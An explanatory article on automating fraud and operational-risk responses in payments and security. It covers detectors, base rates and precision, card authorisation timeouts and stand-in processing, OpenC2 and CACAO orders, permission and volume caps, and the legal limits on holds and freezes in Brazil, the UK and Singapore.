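# Automatic action on operational risk: connecting detection systems to stops, holds and freezes, and keeping the connection safe

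## What it means to automate the response to operational risk

Automatic action on operational risk means letting a detection system stop, delay or restrict an activity before anyone has looked at the case. Banks use it to refuse card payments that resemble fraud, cloud companies to take failing machines out of service, and factories to shut down overheating equipment. People write the rules in advance, and software applies them, often within a fraction of a second.

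The term "operational risk" comes from banking regulation. It usually means the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from events outside the bank. This definition is in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, an international standard on how much capital banks must hold against such losses (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets). The definition includes legal risk, such as exposure to fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

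The Committee sorts these losses into seven types of event. Two are internal fraud, such as embezzlement by staff, and external fraud, which includes forgery, theft and damage from hacking. A third covers processing errors, such as data-entry mistakes and missed deadlines, and a fourth covers breakdowns of hardware, software, telecommunications and utilities. The other three concern employment and workplace safety, the treatment of clients, and damage to physical assets.

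The Committee's examples also include model errors and the faulty operation of models and systems. So a detector (a model or set of rules that examines an event and rates how suspicious it is) can itself be a source of operational risk. A bank that installs one to cut its fraud losses could lose money in a new way, for instance if a software fault makes the detector refuse thousands of good payments. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines for bank managers, says that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones, though it gives no figures, and that they introduce risks that banks must then manage.

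Banks came to automatic action late. The Basel Committee made operational risk a separate category in papers published between 1999 and 2001, according to McKinsey's *The future of operational-risk management in financial services*. For the next decade, banks concentrated on reporting losses, having business units assess their own risks, and building capital models, none of which stops a loss while it is happening. McKinsey, a consultancy with a commercial interest in such projects, urged banks to replace manual assessments with real-time detection and action.

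### The loop in five parts

An automated response works as a loop with five parts: observe, score, decide, act, and learn from the outcome.

Observing means collecting data about an event while it is under way. The detector then turns the data into a score that indicates how suspicious the event is. The score is a probability only if somebody has calibrated it, which means checking, for example, that about nine in ten events scoring 0.9 are harmful. Deciding means choosing what to do about the score, most simply by taking a given action when it exceeds a threshold. The action may be a hold, which delays one transaction until a person or system releases or refuses it; a block, which refuses the transaction outright; or a freeze, which suspends a whole account or service. Finally, the organisation finds out whether the event was harmful and uses the answer to correct the detector or move the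 threshold.

Designers can automate some of these parts and leave others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made this point about automation in general. Their model separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, which correspond closely to observing, scoring, deciding and acting. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can make new demands on the operator. For example, a fraud analyst whose employer automates the scoring judges the payments that the detector has picked out instead of searching for suspicious ones.

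Learning gets worse when the other four parts run without people. A fraudulent payment that goes through usually leads to a complaint, but when software refuses a payment, nobody can observe what would have happened. *PixSim*, by Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), points out this missing evidence and presents a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix. Unlike a bank, the researchers can get round the problem because they generated the transactions themselves and know which ones were fraudulent.

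### One suspicious transfer, with and without an analyst

Suppose a customer tries to send €1,900 from her usual phone to an account she has never paid before. The bank's software records the amount, the time, the device and her payment history. It may also have some facts about the recipient. On Pix, for example, the paying bank can look up the age of the receiving account, how many payments it has recently handled, and whether other institutions have reported it for fraud. In this case, the receiving account is nine days old. The detector returns a score of 0.93, above the bank's threshold of 0.90.

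In the version with an analyst, the software holds the transfer and puts it in a queue. The analyst opens the case, sees the new account and the unusual amount, and calls the customer. The customer might explain that the money is a deposit on a flat and forward the landlord's contract, in which case the analyst releases the transfer. Or she might say that a man from the bank's security department told her to move her savings somewhere safe, in which case the analyst refuses the transfer and records an attempted fraud. Either way, the bank gains a labelled example for its detector.

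Without the analyst, the software compares the score of 0.93 with the threshold of 0.90 and refuses the transfer. The customer sees a message on her phone a moment later. The refusal saves her €1,900 if a fraudster was coaching her. But if she was paying a deposit on a flat, she may lose the flat, and the bank will learn of its mistake only if she complains. The only human judgement left is the choice of threshold, which somebody made weeks earlier for all customers.

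Fraudsters often trick customers by telephone into sending them money. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses data from payment firms across the European Economic Area. In these cases the genuine customer logs in and approves the payment, so an identity check does not detect the fraud. The detector has to rely on the circumstances of the payment, which can be the same for innocent payments.

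### Counting the errors

A loop can go wrong in two ways. A false stop is a hold, block or freeze on legitimate activity, like the refused deposit. A missed case is harmful activity that the loop lets through. The number of each that an organisation should expect depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful.

The base rate of fraud in payments is tiny. The EBA and ECB counted about 17.06 million fraudulent card payments in 2024 out of 111.05 billion, or 0.015%. The count covers only payments that went through, so the share among all attempted payments, including those that banks refused, must be higher. This example uses a round figure of 150 frauds per million payments and a hypothetical detector that stops 80% of them and wrongly stops one legitimate payment in a thousand.

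| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopped | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Let through | 30 | 998,850 | 998,880 |
| Total | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

The table contains 1,000 false stops and 30 missed cases. Recall, the share of harmful events that the loop stopped, is 120 out of 150, or 80%. Precision, the share of stopped events that were harmful, is 120 out of 1,120, or just under 11%. Roughly eight of every nine customers whose payments this detector stops have done nothing wrong, even though it stops only 0.1% of legitimate payments.

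Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The imagined detector handles 99.90% of all payments correctly. A bank that switched it off and let everything through would stop no fraud, but would still handle 99.985% of payments correctly.

The dependence on the base rate is easy to write down. Let p be the base rate, r the recall, and f the share of legitimate events that the detector wrongly stops. Out of all events, the loop correctly stops a share r × p and wrongly stops a share f × (1 − p), so

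precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is very small, 1 − p is almost 1, so precision depends on how f compares with r × p. If r stays at 80% and f at 0.1%, the same detector's precision varies widely between kinds of payment. For card payments made remotely, mostly online, the EBA and ECB put the fraud rate at 0.068% by number, which gives a precision of about 35%. For credit transfers the rate is 0.002%, and precision is about 1.6%. To reach 50% precision on credit transfers, the detector could wrongly stop no more than about one legitimate transfer in 62,500. An organisation cannot infer the precision of its own loop from a supplier's test results, because the supplier may have tested on data with a far higher share of fraud.

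The phrase "false-positive rate" is confusing for the same reason. Statisticians use it for f, which is 0.1% in the table, but practitioners often use it for the share of alerts that prove wrong, which is 89%. McKinsey reports false-positive rates above 90% for some rule-based alerts on cyber risk and trading, and as high as 96% in one global bank's search for money laundering. These figures make sense only as shares of alerts, because a detector that flagged 96% of legitimate activity would be useless.

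Recall, too, can be measured by number or by value. Zeimarani and colleagues measure it by value, as the share of victims' money that a policy flags or blocks before settlement. A loop that catches many small frauds but misses a few large ones can have high recall by number and low recall by value. The difference matters most for credit transfers, where the average fraudulent payment in 2024 was €2,155, compared with €76 for cards.

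### Alerts, recommendations and actions

People use "automation" for three arrangements that give software very different amounts of power. With an automatic alert, software notifies a person that something looks wrong, and the person works out what to do. With an automatic recommendation, software also proposes a response, such as "refuse this transfer", and a person accepts or rejects it. With automatic action, the only one of the three that forms a closed loop, the detector's output triggers the response without a person deciding.

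A detector that is tolerable as a source of alerts can be harmful when its alerts trigger action automatically. At the bank with the 96% false-positive rate, wrong alerts took up investigators' time, and McKinsey estimates that better data quickly saved 35,000 hours. If each alert had blocked a payment, 24 of every 25 blocks would have affected a customer who had done nothing wrong.

Real systems often mix the arrangements. What Zeimarani and colleagues call an "alert" also holds the transfer while an analyst reviews it. The analyst may decide the outcome, but software imposes the hold and lets the transfer settle if no analyst reaches the case in time, so the system contains a small closed loop around a human decision.

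Surveys of automation in finance seldom make these distinctions, so it is hard to say how common closed loops are. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 80% of the responding firms had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. These results are self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. The Stack, a technology news site, reported on the 2024 edition that 2% of uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making. The two 2% figures cannot be compared directly, because the 2024 figure counts uses of AI and the 2026 figure counts firms.

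Neither figure covers the oldest kind of closed loop, which needs no AI. A single line of code can refuse any card payment above a fixed limit without a person deciding, and a firm could run thousands of such rules while truthfully reporting that it gives its AI agents little autonomy.

### Why the pressure to close the loop has grown

Instant payments leave less time to intervene because they settle in seconds. On a system such as Brazil's Pix, the sender's bank cannot reverse them afterwards, and in 2025 the country's official recovery mechanism returned only about 9% of the money in the fraud claims it accepted. In the EU countries with complete data, instant transfers grew over three years from just under 10% to nearly 16% of euro credit transfers by number. The EBA and ECB report that the number of instant transfers rose by 98% over that time and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%,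 although the value of fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments. Since October 2025 most payment providers in the euro area have had to be able to send instant transfers. *The future of fraud fighting* (nocash.ro, 2026) summarises a report in which EBA Clearing, a company that runs European payment systems, says that criminals exploit the speed and round-the-clock availability of these payments. An analyst who needs several minutes to review a transfer cannot stop one that settles in seconds unless software has already held it.

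## How a detector is connected to the systems that act

Designers can connect a detector to a payment system in two basic ways. In an in-path arrangement, the transaction waits until the detector returns a result. In an after-the-fact arrangement, the transaction goes ahead while the detector examines a copy of the data, and any stop or reversal comes later. The choice determines how much time the detector has and which losses it can prevent.

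### Waiting for an answer or acting afterwards

An in-path detector usually has a few seconds at most to respond. Stripe, a payments company, issues cards for other businesses and lets their software approve or decline purchases. The software has two seconds to reply, according to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*. Increase, which offers a similar service, allows four seconds for card purchases, according to its *Real-time decisions* documentation. Slash, another card provider, sets a default limit of 1.5 seconds.

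The model can use only part of this time. Increase's customers have to fetch the purchase details, decide, and send their answer before the deadline. Increase does not resend a request that isn't delivered. If messages take 300 milliseconds to travel and looking up the cardholder's history takes 700, Slash's limit leaves half a second for everything else.

Working this fast can prevent the loss completely, because a declined payment moves no money. But every legitimate payment also has to wait for the detector, so a slow detector delays them all.

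A detector that runs after a payment can take hours and use later evidence, such as a second purchase on the same card in another city. This suits card payments because an approval only reserves the money, which the merchant collects later. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), a merchant has 72 hours to turn an approved online purchase into a decline if it believes in good faith that the purchase is fraudulent. It must cancel the full amount, tell the customer that the purchase cannot go through, and provide contact details for questions. A shop that ships its goods after two days can therefore use a detector that takes an hour, but a shop that sells downloads would catch the fraud only after handing over the file.

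An order that arrives an hour after an instant transfer is too late to bring the money back, but it can still freeze the account before the next transfer. A bank may therefore want a fast detector that checks each transfer before it goes through and a slower one that runs afterward.

### A card purchase, from message to log

When a customer taps a card, the merchant sends the card data to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorisation request to the card network, which passes it to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes this route. On Mastercard's network, the request is message type 0100 and the issuer's reply is type 0110.

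The issuer's software first turns the request into features, the numbers that a detector takes as input. Some come straight from the message, such as the amount and the type of merchant. Others need stored data. For example, a €400 purchase is more suspicious if it is the card's sixth in ten minutes. The detector then combines the features into a score. Visa says its systems produce a score from 0 to 99 in milliseconds.

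Next, a set of written rules, separate from the model, turns the score into an approval or a refusal. Some rules don't need a score. Stripe declines a purchase that exceeds the available balance without consulting the business customer's software. According to an earlier description, Stripe's *Issued card authorizations*, fixed spending controls also run before that software. If the business has not connected any decision software, Stripe approves purchases that pass the fixed checks.

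Finally, the software sends the reply and writes a log entry. A useful entry contains the features, the score, the model version, the rule that applied, the decision and which system made it. Stripe, for example, records when its fallback rules made the decision and whether the cause was a missed deadline or an invalid reply. Without that record, an analyst might blame the model for refusals that the fallback rules made.

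Visa reports that Decision Manager, its fraud-management product for merchants, resolves 98.83% of transactions automatically. This figure includes both approvals and refusals, and most are presumably approvals, since most payments are legitimate. It does not show how many of the refusals were correct.

### When the issuer does not answer

If the issuer misses the deadline, Mastercard sends the request to stand-in processing, where the network or another provider decides on the issuer's behalf. Visa has a similar service for every issuer on its network. The service takes milliseconds and follows parameters that each issuer sets, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

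Mastercard sets default daily limits on what stand-in processing may approve for each card, and issuers can raise these limits but not lower them. So a bank whose authorisation system goes offline cannot normally tell the network to refuse every payment until the system is back. The issuer is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves. Issuers in the European Economic Area and the UK can use a different backup service, but it must also be able to approve payments, and the same minimum limits apply.

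The backup may contain a detector of its own. Mastercard advertises a stand-in service whose AI uses more than 200 variables and can factor in the issuer's spending limits for individual cards. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*, a notice to card issuers, describes a second backup, Mastercard's X-Code processing, which applies when neither the issuer nor the stand-in service can decide. In June 2026 Mastercard extended X-Code to payments in which a substitute number replaces the card number.

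Issuers therefore need to know who made each decision. Increase's software marks the authorisations that Visa decided and gives a reason for each, such as Increase being too slow.

Every in-path connection needs a similar default. Stripe's customers choose in advance whether a missing answer counts as an approval (failing open) or a refusal (failing closed). They can also supply a short list of rules for Stripe to apply instead.

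A slow detector can cost the issuer money even if no fraud gets through. In Europe, Mastercard considers an issuer's performance substandard if timeouts and system faults affect more than 1% of its transactions in two months out of any six. Penalties start at $15,000, and Mastercard can require the issuer to use its stand-in service.

### Why the rules stay separate from the model

An organisation that keeps its rules separate from the detection model, instead of training a single model to output "approve" or "refuse" directly, can change its policy without retraining anything.

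*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes how Amazon's fraud system merges the scores of several detectors into one, using weights that it updates as new cases of fraud come to light. A separate boundary, based on this score and the price of the order, determines which orders go through and which go to a human investigator. *FraudFox* computes a set of good settings in advance so that managers can switch between them when, for example, the company has more investigators or decides to tolerate smaller losses. It also replaces the exact boundary, which is a curve, with a few straight lines because these are easier to run in production.

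The rule layer also contains obligations that no score should override. In Europe and several other regions, Mastercard requires issuers to decline a purchase if the card's chip fails and the terminal falls back on the magnetic stripe. Other obligations limit when issuers can decline a payment. Where European rules on customer authentication apply, merchants can mark certain payments as low-risk, and an issuer may automatically decline these only if its monitoring suggests a high risk of fraud or if a series of small payments has exceeded a set limit.

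Separate rules are also easier to test. A bank can run last month's scores through a proposed rule and count the extra payments it would have stopped. But the rules still depend on the model. If a new version scores payments at 0.85 that used to get 0.92, a threshold of 0.90 will let them through, so somebody has to check the thresholds whenever the model changes.

### What an order to act should contain

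An in-path detector can reply with yes or no because the reply is about one payment. An order sent after the fact arrives on its own, so it has to contain everything the receiving system needs.

Cybersecurity engineers have an open language for such orders, OpenC2. The approved version is *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019), from the industry standards body OASIS, which published a draft of version 2.0 in 2024. Banks can freeze an account without OpenC2, but its fields are a convenient checklist for the order. Suppose the recipient's bank wants to freeze the nine-day-old account that was about to receive the €1,900 transfer.

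| Part of the order | Example | Equivalent in the OpenC2 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Freeze outgoing transfers from account 4417 | Action and target |
| Reason | Score 0.98; three fraud reports in two days | Comment |
| Expiry | 24 hours from now | Stop time or duration |
| Requester | Fraud detector B, with digital signature | Sender and signature |
| Protection against repeats | Order number 8841 | Request or command identifier |
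| Undo | Cancel order 8841 | "Cancel", with the earlier command as target |

An OpenC2 order without an expiry time lasts forever, and it is easy to forget to set one, so a bank would do well to reject any freeze that lacks an end date. Card payments have an expiry built in. The issuer must release the money reserved for an approved purchase after seven days, or 30 days for an estimated amount such as a hotel bill, even if the merchant never cancels the purchase.

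Order numbers can be used to identify repeated orders. If the detector sends an order and gets no reply, either the order or the reply may have been lost. The detector should try again, but the receiving system may then get the same order twice. Freezing an account twice does no harm, but refunding €1,900 twice does, and so does extending a freeze by 24 hours every time the message arrives. To prevent this, the receiving system has to be programmed to keep a list of the orders it has carried out and, when a number comes up again, return the earlier result without repeating the action.

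Order numbers also matter when an action has to be undone. On Mastercard's network, a message that cancels a payment must refer to the original request, and the issuer has 60 minutes after matching the two to release the money. If one detector freezes an account for suspected fraud and another freezes it because the password has leaked, "cancel order 8841" lifts only one of the freezes, whereas "unfreeze account 4417" may lift both. Cancelling an order can't undo its side effects, such as a rent payment that failed during the freeze.

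The receiving system also has to check who sent the order. Slash signs its messages with a code computed from a shared secret, the message's identifier, the time and the content. If an attacker changes the content, the code no longer matches. Because the code also covers the time, the receiver can reject an old message that someone has recorded and resent.

A detector should not treat an order as completed until it receives confirmation. OpenC2 has separate status codes for "accepted but not finished" and "succeeded", and only the second shows that an account has been frozen.

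### Security playbooks

Security teams often need to take several actions in a fixed order, which they write down in playbooks. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a specification from 2023, defines a common playbook format that people and software can read. Each step has a command and a pointer to the next step, and can have a time limit and a separate branch for failure. A command may be automatic, such as an OpenC2 order, or manual, such as an instruction to call a colleague.

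Suppose a detector reports malware on a laptop. A playbook might check whether the machine is on a list of critical equipment. If it is, the person on call decides what to do in a manual step. If not, the software simultaneously disables the user's login and sends the OpenC2 order "contain", which isolates the laptop from the network. If the laptop does not confirm within a minute, the failure branch alerts the person on call.

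Disabling the login takes some extra work because OpenC2's standard targets include devices, files and network addresses but not user accounts. The team would have to use an extension of the language or send a command directly to the login system. The software could also complete only one of the two actions, for example isolating the laptop but leaving the login active. OASIS advises authors to consider adding steps that roll back the changes when one of several parallel actions fails.

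CACAO separates mitigation, which limits the damage, from remediation, which repairs it. Isolating the laptop is mitigation, and the team normally reverses it after removing the malware. A playbook for the night shift should therefore include steps to reconnect the laptop and restore the login, or the user may still be locked out days later.

Authors can also give a playbook an impact score from 0 to 100 for the disruption that running it might cause, separate from the severity of the threat. OASIS suggests that a playbook that only investigates could score 1, while one that quarantines laptops would score higher. The scores are subjective, but an organisation could use them to let low-impact playbooks run unattended and require a person's approval for the rest. Playbooks can also have signatures and expiry dates. OASIS expects that most shared playbooks, despite the common format, will need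 changes before another organisation can run them.

Neither standard makes a detector more accurate. The OpenC2 draft assumes that a person or system has already detected the event and decided that action is warranted. If the detector is wrong, a correctly signed order with a reason and an expiry time can still isolate the wrong laptop.

### Permissions and caps

A detector needs credentials to send orders, and these should cover only the actions on an approved list. A fraud detector may need to hold transfers and freeze accounts, but it does not need to send money, change a customer's address or delete log entries. If an attacker steals its credentials, or a software fault produces strange orders, the receiving system can refuse anything outside the list. OpenC2 has a code for this refusal and also lets a receiving system report which actions it supports on which targets. Each detector should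 have its own credentials, so that staff can revoke one detector's access without disabling the others.

The receiving system should also cap the number of orders per hour, because the list does not stop a detector from using a permitted action far too often. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and uses the detector from the earlier example, which stops 1,120 payments per million. That is about 47 stops an hour, so a cap of 200 leaves room for busy periods. If a fault made the detector refuse every payment, the bank would reach the cap in about 17 seconds. Without a cap, it would refuse almost 42,000 payments in the first hour.

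A cap on the number of orders is not enough, because one order can affect many people. An OpenC2 receiver can report a maximum number of requests per minute, but a single request can block a range of 256 network addresses. In payments, refusing one payroll file may leave a whole company's staff without wages, which is much worse than refusing 200 grocery purchases. A second cap, on the total value of the payments stopped, makes it more likely that a person will check the payroll file before it is refused.

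The system that carries out the orders should enforce the caps, since a faulty detector may also miscount its own orders. However, in a real attack with thousands of fraudulent payments, a cap of 200 would cut off the defence when the bank needs it most. An alert at 100 refusals gives staff time to find out whether they are dealing with an attack or a fault, and to raise the cap or switch the detector off.

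The table below combines these pieces into a policy for ordinary bank transfers, excluding instant ones. The bank and its numbers are imaginary. Here, the bank would refuse the €1,900 transfer with a score of 0.93. If the customer then proved that she was paying a deposit on a flat, staff could allow that transfer once without lowering the threshold for everybody else.

| Score | Command | Expiry | Undo | Cap per hour |
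|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | Release the transfer | None | None once the money has moved | None |
| 0.60 to below 0.90 | Hold the transfer and ask the customer to confirm it | 30 minutes, then refuse | Release the transfer | 500 transfers |
| 0.90 to below 0.98 | Refuse the transfer | None | Allow the same transfer once | 200 transfers or €500,000 |
| 0.98 and above | Refuse the transfer and freeze outgoing transfers from the account | Freeze ends after 2 hours | Cancel the freeze by its order number; allow the same transfer once | 20 accounts |
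| No score within half a second | Release transfers up to €100 and hold larger ones | 30 minutes, then refuse | Release the transfer | 50 holds, then call the person on duty |

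## Which action for which level of risk

An organisation can do more with a suspicious event than allow or refuse it. For payments, the options range from logging the event to shutting down the whole service. A high score from the detection system is a poor reason on its own to choose a severe action, because the right choice also depends on how much harm the event could do and whom the action would affect.

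### Seven actions, from mildest to most severe

| Action | Can it be undone? | Scope | Duration | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Nothing to undo | Nobody notices | None | The payment goes through |
| Warn the user | Nothing to undo | One payment | Seconds | The payment goes through if the user continues |
| Ask for further authentication | Yes, when the user passes the check | One payment or login | Seconds to minutes | The payment fails |
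| Hold | Yes, apart from the lost time | One payment | Minutes to days | Release or refusal, depending on the rule |
| Block | Only by paying again | One payment | Permanent for that payment | The refusal stands |
| Freeze | Access can return, but missed payments may have lasting effects | All payments of a person or firm | Hours to years | It continues unless it has an end date |
| Stop a whole system | The service can restart, usually with a backlog | Every user | Minutes to days | The system stays off |

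The order reflects how much each action normally takes away from the people it affects. It has exceptions. For example, a three-day hold on somebody's wages does more damage than a refused card payment for a coffee.

Recording an event prevents a loss only if somebody can act on the record in time. Zeimarani and colleagues cite a Brazilian case in which mules (people who receive stolen money and pass it on) forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived. An analyst who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop the transfer but can use the log to improve the detector.

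A warning delays a legitimate customer by a few seconds. It can be specific, for example a message that the bank's staff never ask customers to move their savings to a "safe account". But a fraudster who is still on the phone can tell the customer to expect the message and ignore it.

Further authentication, such as a fingerprint or a one-time code, stops a thief who has only a stolen password. It does little against the telephone scams described earlier, in which the genuine customer passes the check. She may even visit the branch in person, as PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) points out. If a bank suspects this kind of scam, it should go straight to a hold instead of working up the list. To do that, it has to know which kind of fraud it suspects, which a single score does not show.

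Two holds of the same length can have very different effects, depending on what happens by default when nobody responds in time. The imaginary bank in the previous section refuses a held transfer that the customer does not confirm in time, whereas on Pix, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, a held transfer settles if nobody reviews it. An organisation should choose the default with nights and weekends in mind, because that is when it will apply most often.

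Stopping a whole system is the only action on the list that does not require anyone to tell harmful events from harmless ones. It therefore suits situations where the organisation can no longer do so, such as when an intruder can create payments that look genuine. Stock exchanges similarly use trading halts to stop a market. In AI research, the central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the control system goes down.

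### Probability and size of harm

Risk has two parts, the probability that an event is harmful and the size of the harm if it is. For a payment, multiplying them gives the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of fraud × money lost if it is fraud.

A calibrated score supplies only the first part. The imaginary bank has thresholds of 0.60 for a hold and 0.90 for a refusal, and considers the amount only if the detector fails to respond. Here is how its policy would handle three invented cases, assuming the scores are calibrated.

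| Case | Score | Money at risk | Expected loss | Action by score alone | Better action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Payment for a concert ticket to a seller whom other buyers have reported | 0.95 | €15 | €14.25 | Refuse | Refuse, without an analyst |
| Company's payment for a machine, to a supplier with a new account number | 0.02 | €400,000 | €8,000 | Release | Hold and call the supplier |
| Salary run for 300 employees, 12 of them with new account numbers | 0.70 | €30,000 | €21,000 | Hold for 30 minutes, then refuse | Release 288 payments, hold 12 |

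The concert ticket payment is small and likely fraudulent. Refusing it is reasonable, because 19 of 20 such payments are fraudulent and a genuine buyer loses little. An analyst's review isn't worthwhile, since a few minutes of the analyst's time cost about as much as the ticket. But if the score had been 0.98, the policy would also have frozen all outgoing transfers from the account because of a €15 payment.

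Looking at one ticket can also understate the harm. If 300 people each send €15 to the same seller, the loss is €4,500. The bank should add up the recent payments to the seller's account and consider acting on that account, not the buyers'. In other kinds of fraud, a small payment may be a test. A thief with a stolen card number might spend €2 to find out whether the card works, and the money at risk is then everything the thief could still spend on it.

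The payment for the machine is unlikely to be fraud, but the loss would be very large if it were. Its expected loss is more than 500 times that of the ticket, yet the policy releases this payment and refuses the other. Lowering the refusal threshold to 0.02 would not solve this, because 49 of 50 payments with this score are legitimate. The bank needs an action that does little harm to those 49 and has a good chance of exposing the fraud. It could hold the payment and ask the company to call the supplier, using a telephone number from an old contract instead of the one in the email that announced the new account.

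A lawsuit over a $390,000 scam in the United States alleges that employees of the bank PNC missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days, PYMNTS reports. If the allegation is correct, a check after the first transaction could have saved the money in the second.

The salary run is harder, because stopping it harms people who have no part in the dispute. The file pays 300 employees €2,500 each, or €750,000 in total. The detector rates it moderately suspicious because someone uploaded it from a new computer and changed 12 account numbers. Under the policy, the bank holds the whole file and asks the firm to confirm it. If nobody confirms within 30 minutes, perhaps because the payroll clerk is at lunch, the bank refuses the file and all 300 employees go unpaid, even though there was a 30% chance that nothing was wrong.

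The bank can do better by checking the individual payments in the file. The 288 unchanged accounts received wages last month, so paying them is fairly safe even if an intruder uploaded the file, provided the amounts are also unchanged. The other 12 payments, worth €30,000, are the suspicious ones. If the bank holds only these and calls the firm's finance department, it protects almost all the money a thief could take and delays the wages of 12 people instead of 300. If the bank's software can only accept or reject the whole file, a short hold with a phone call is still better than an automatic refusal. Holding payments is much easier when the firm sends the file two days before payday.

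A larger expected loss justifies more effort on a check, but a lower probability means that a severe action would hit innocent people more often. A payment with a large expected loss and a low probability therefore justifies a careful check, but not a refusal.

An organisation can also cap harm without estimating any probability. In Brazil, individuals can send at most R$1,000 by Pix between 20:00 and 06:00 unless they have requested a higher limit. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025), slides from a meeting with payment firms, banks may base the limit for each transaction entirely on the customer's risk profile and behaviour, and may set it to zero while location services on the customer's phone are off. Such limits reduce the loss from frauds that the detector misses, but they also stop legitimate large payments.

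### How long a payment may wait

Brazil's central bank limits how long a bank can hold a suspicious payment. A normal Pix transfer must settle within 40 seconds of the customer's order. If the sending bank suspects fraud, Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* allows it up to 30 minutes to authorise the transfer between 8:00 and 20:00 on business days, and up to 60 minutes at all other times. The bank must tell the customer that the transfer is under suspicion and let her cancel it during the analysis, so she can stop the transfer if she realises she has been talking to a fraudster. The longer limits do not apply to cash withdrawals through Pix.

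The receiving bank has much more time. It can accept a suspicious transfer, credit the money to the recipient's account and block that sum for up to 72 hours while it investigates. Version 4.4 of Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, a guide to refunds, sets out the steps. The bank notifies the recipient of the block. If it concludes that the payment was fraudulent, it returns the money to the sender; otherwise it releases the money to the recipient. During the block, the recipient can send back the full amount so the payer can use another payment method. The central bank included this option for people whose money has been blocked wrongly, and considers it especially important for urgent payments. For example, a landlord whose tenant's deposit has been blocked could return it and ask for a card payment instead of waiting up to three days.

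These blocks appear to recover a good deal of money. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation, when sending banks did nothing, blocks by receiving banks recovered 15% of victims' money and the official refund mechanism recovered another 6.5%. The researchers fitted the frequency of the blocks to Brazilian data from 2025, so the 15% figure gives an idea of scale but is not an independent test.

The central bank's slides match the action to two levels of suspicion. With a "founded suspicion" of fraud, either bank must reject the transfer. With a mere "suspicion", the sending bank may hold it and the receiving bank must block the money. According to the slides, however, there is no objective criterion for telling the two levels apart. The central bank planned to define one, and in March 2026 this was still on its security agenda (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026). Until it does, one bank may refuse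 a transfer that another would only delay. The guide also lets each receiving bank decide what counts as suspicious, which weakens the duty to block. Neither level depends on the amount, so a bank that wants to treat a R$50 transfer differently from a R$50,000 one has to write that into its own rules.

In the United Kingdom, a sending bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, which took effect that October, allow it to delay until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges. Four days gives the bank time to talk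 to the customer's family or a police officer, which is hardly possible in half an hour, but a delay that long can also make a house purchase fall through.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect in July 2025, gives the police a broader power. If they have reason to believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The person can ask for access to money for living expenses.

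| Rule | Who acts | What the action covers | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, outgoing Pix transfer | Sending bank | One transfer | 30 or 60 minutes |
| Brazil, incoming Pix transfer | Receiving bank | The money from one transfer | 72 hours |
| United Kingdom, delayed payment | Sending bank | One payment | End of the fourth business day after the order |
| Singapore, restriction order | Banks, on police orders | A person's accounts | 30 days, with up to five extensions |
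| Brazil, fraud marking | Customer's bank | A person's Pix payments at that bank | Five years |

### Why a freeze is more than a long hold

The first three rules in the table allow holds, while the restriction order and the fraud marking work as freezes. Their durations also differ greatly, but that difference is secondary.

A hold delays one payment so that the bank can find out something it did not know when the detector produced the score, such as whether the customer checked the new account number with the supplier or whether anyone else has reported the recipient. If the answer is reassuring, the payment goes through and the customer has lost some time. A bank can therefore justify a hold with fairly weak evidence, as long as somebody uses the time. The hold achieves nothing if nobody calls the customer and no new information arrives.

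A freeze also stops payments that the detector hasn't examined. The customer who tried to send €1,900 to a suspicious account now can't pay her electricity bill or buy groceries. A score of 0.98 is evidence about the transfer, but it may be weak evidence about her, because she is the victim if the transfer was a scam. To justify a freeze, a bank needs evidence about the person or the account, such as the customer's statement that she did not log in that morning, or reports from several victims who paid the same recipient.

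Brazil's fraud markings show that an action on a person can extend beyond the account involved. When a receiving bank concludes after a 72-hour block that its customer committed fraud, it returns the money and registers a marking in the central bank's directory. Until September 2025, the marking stopped the customer from using Pix only on the account involved. Since then, it has applied to all the customer's accounts at the bank that made the marking, and that bank must reject every Pix payment to or from the customer, except refunds. The central bank also requires banks to reject payments of any kind, not just Pix transfers, to accounts under well-founded suspicion of involvement in fraud.

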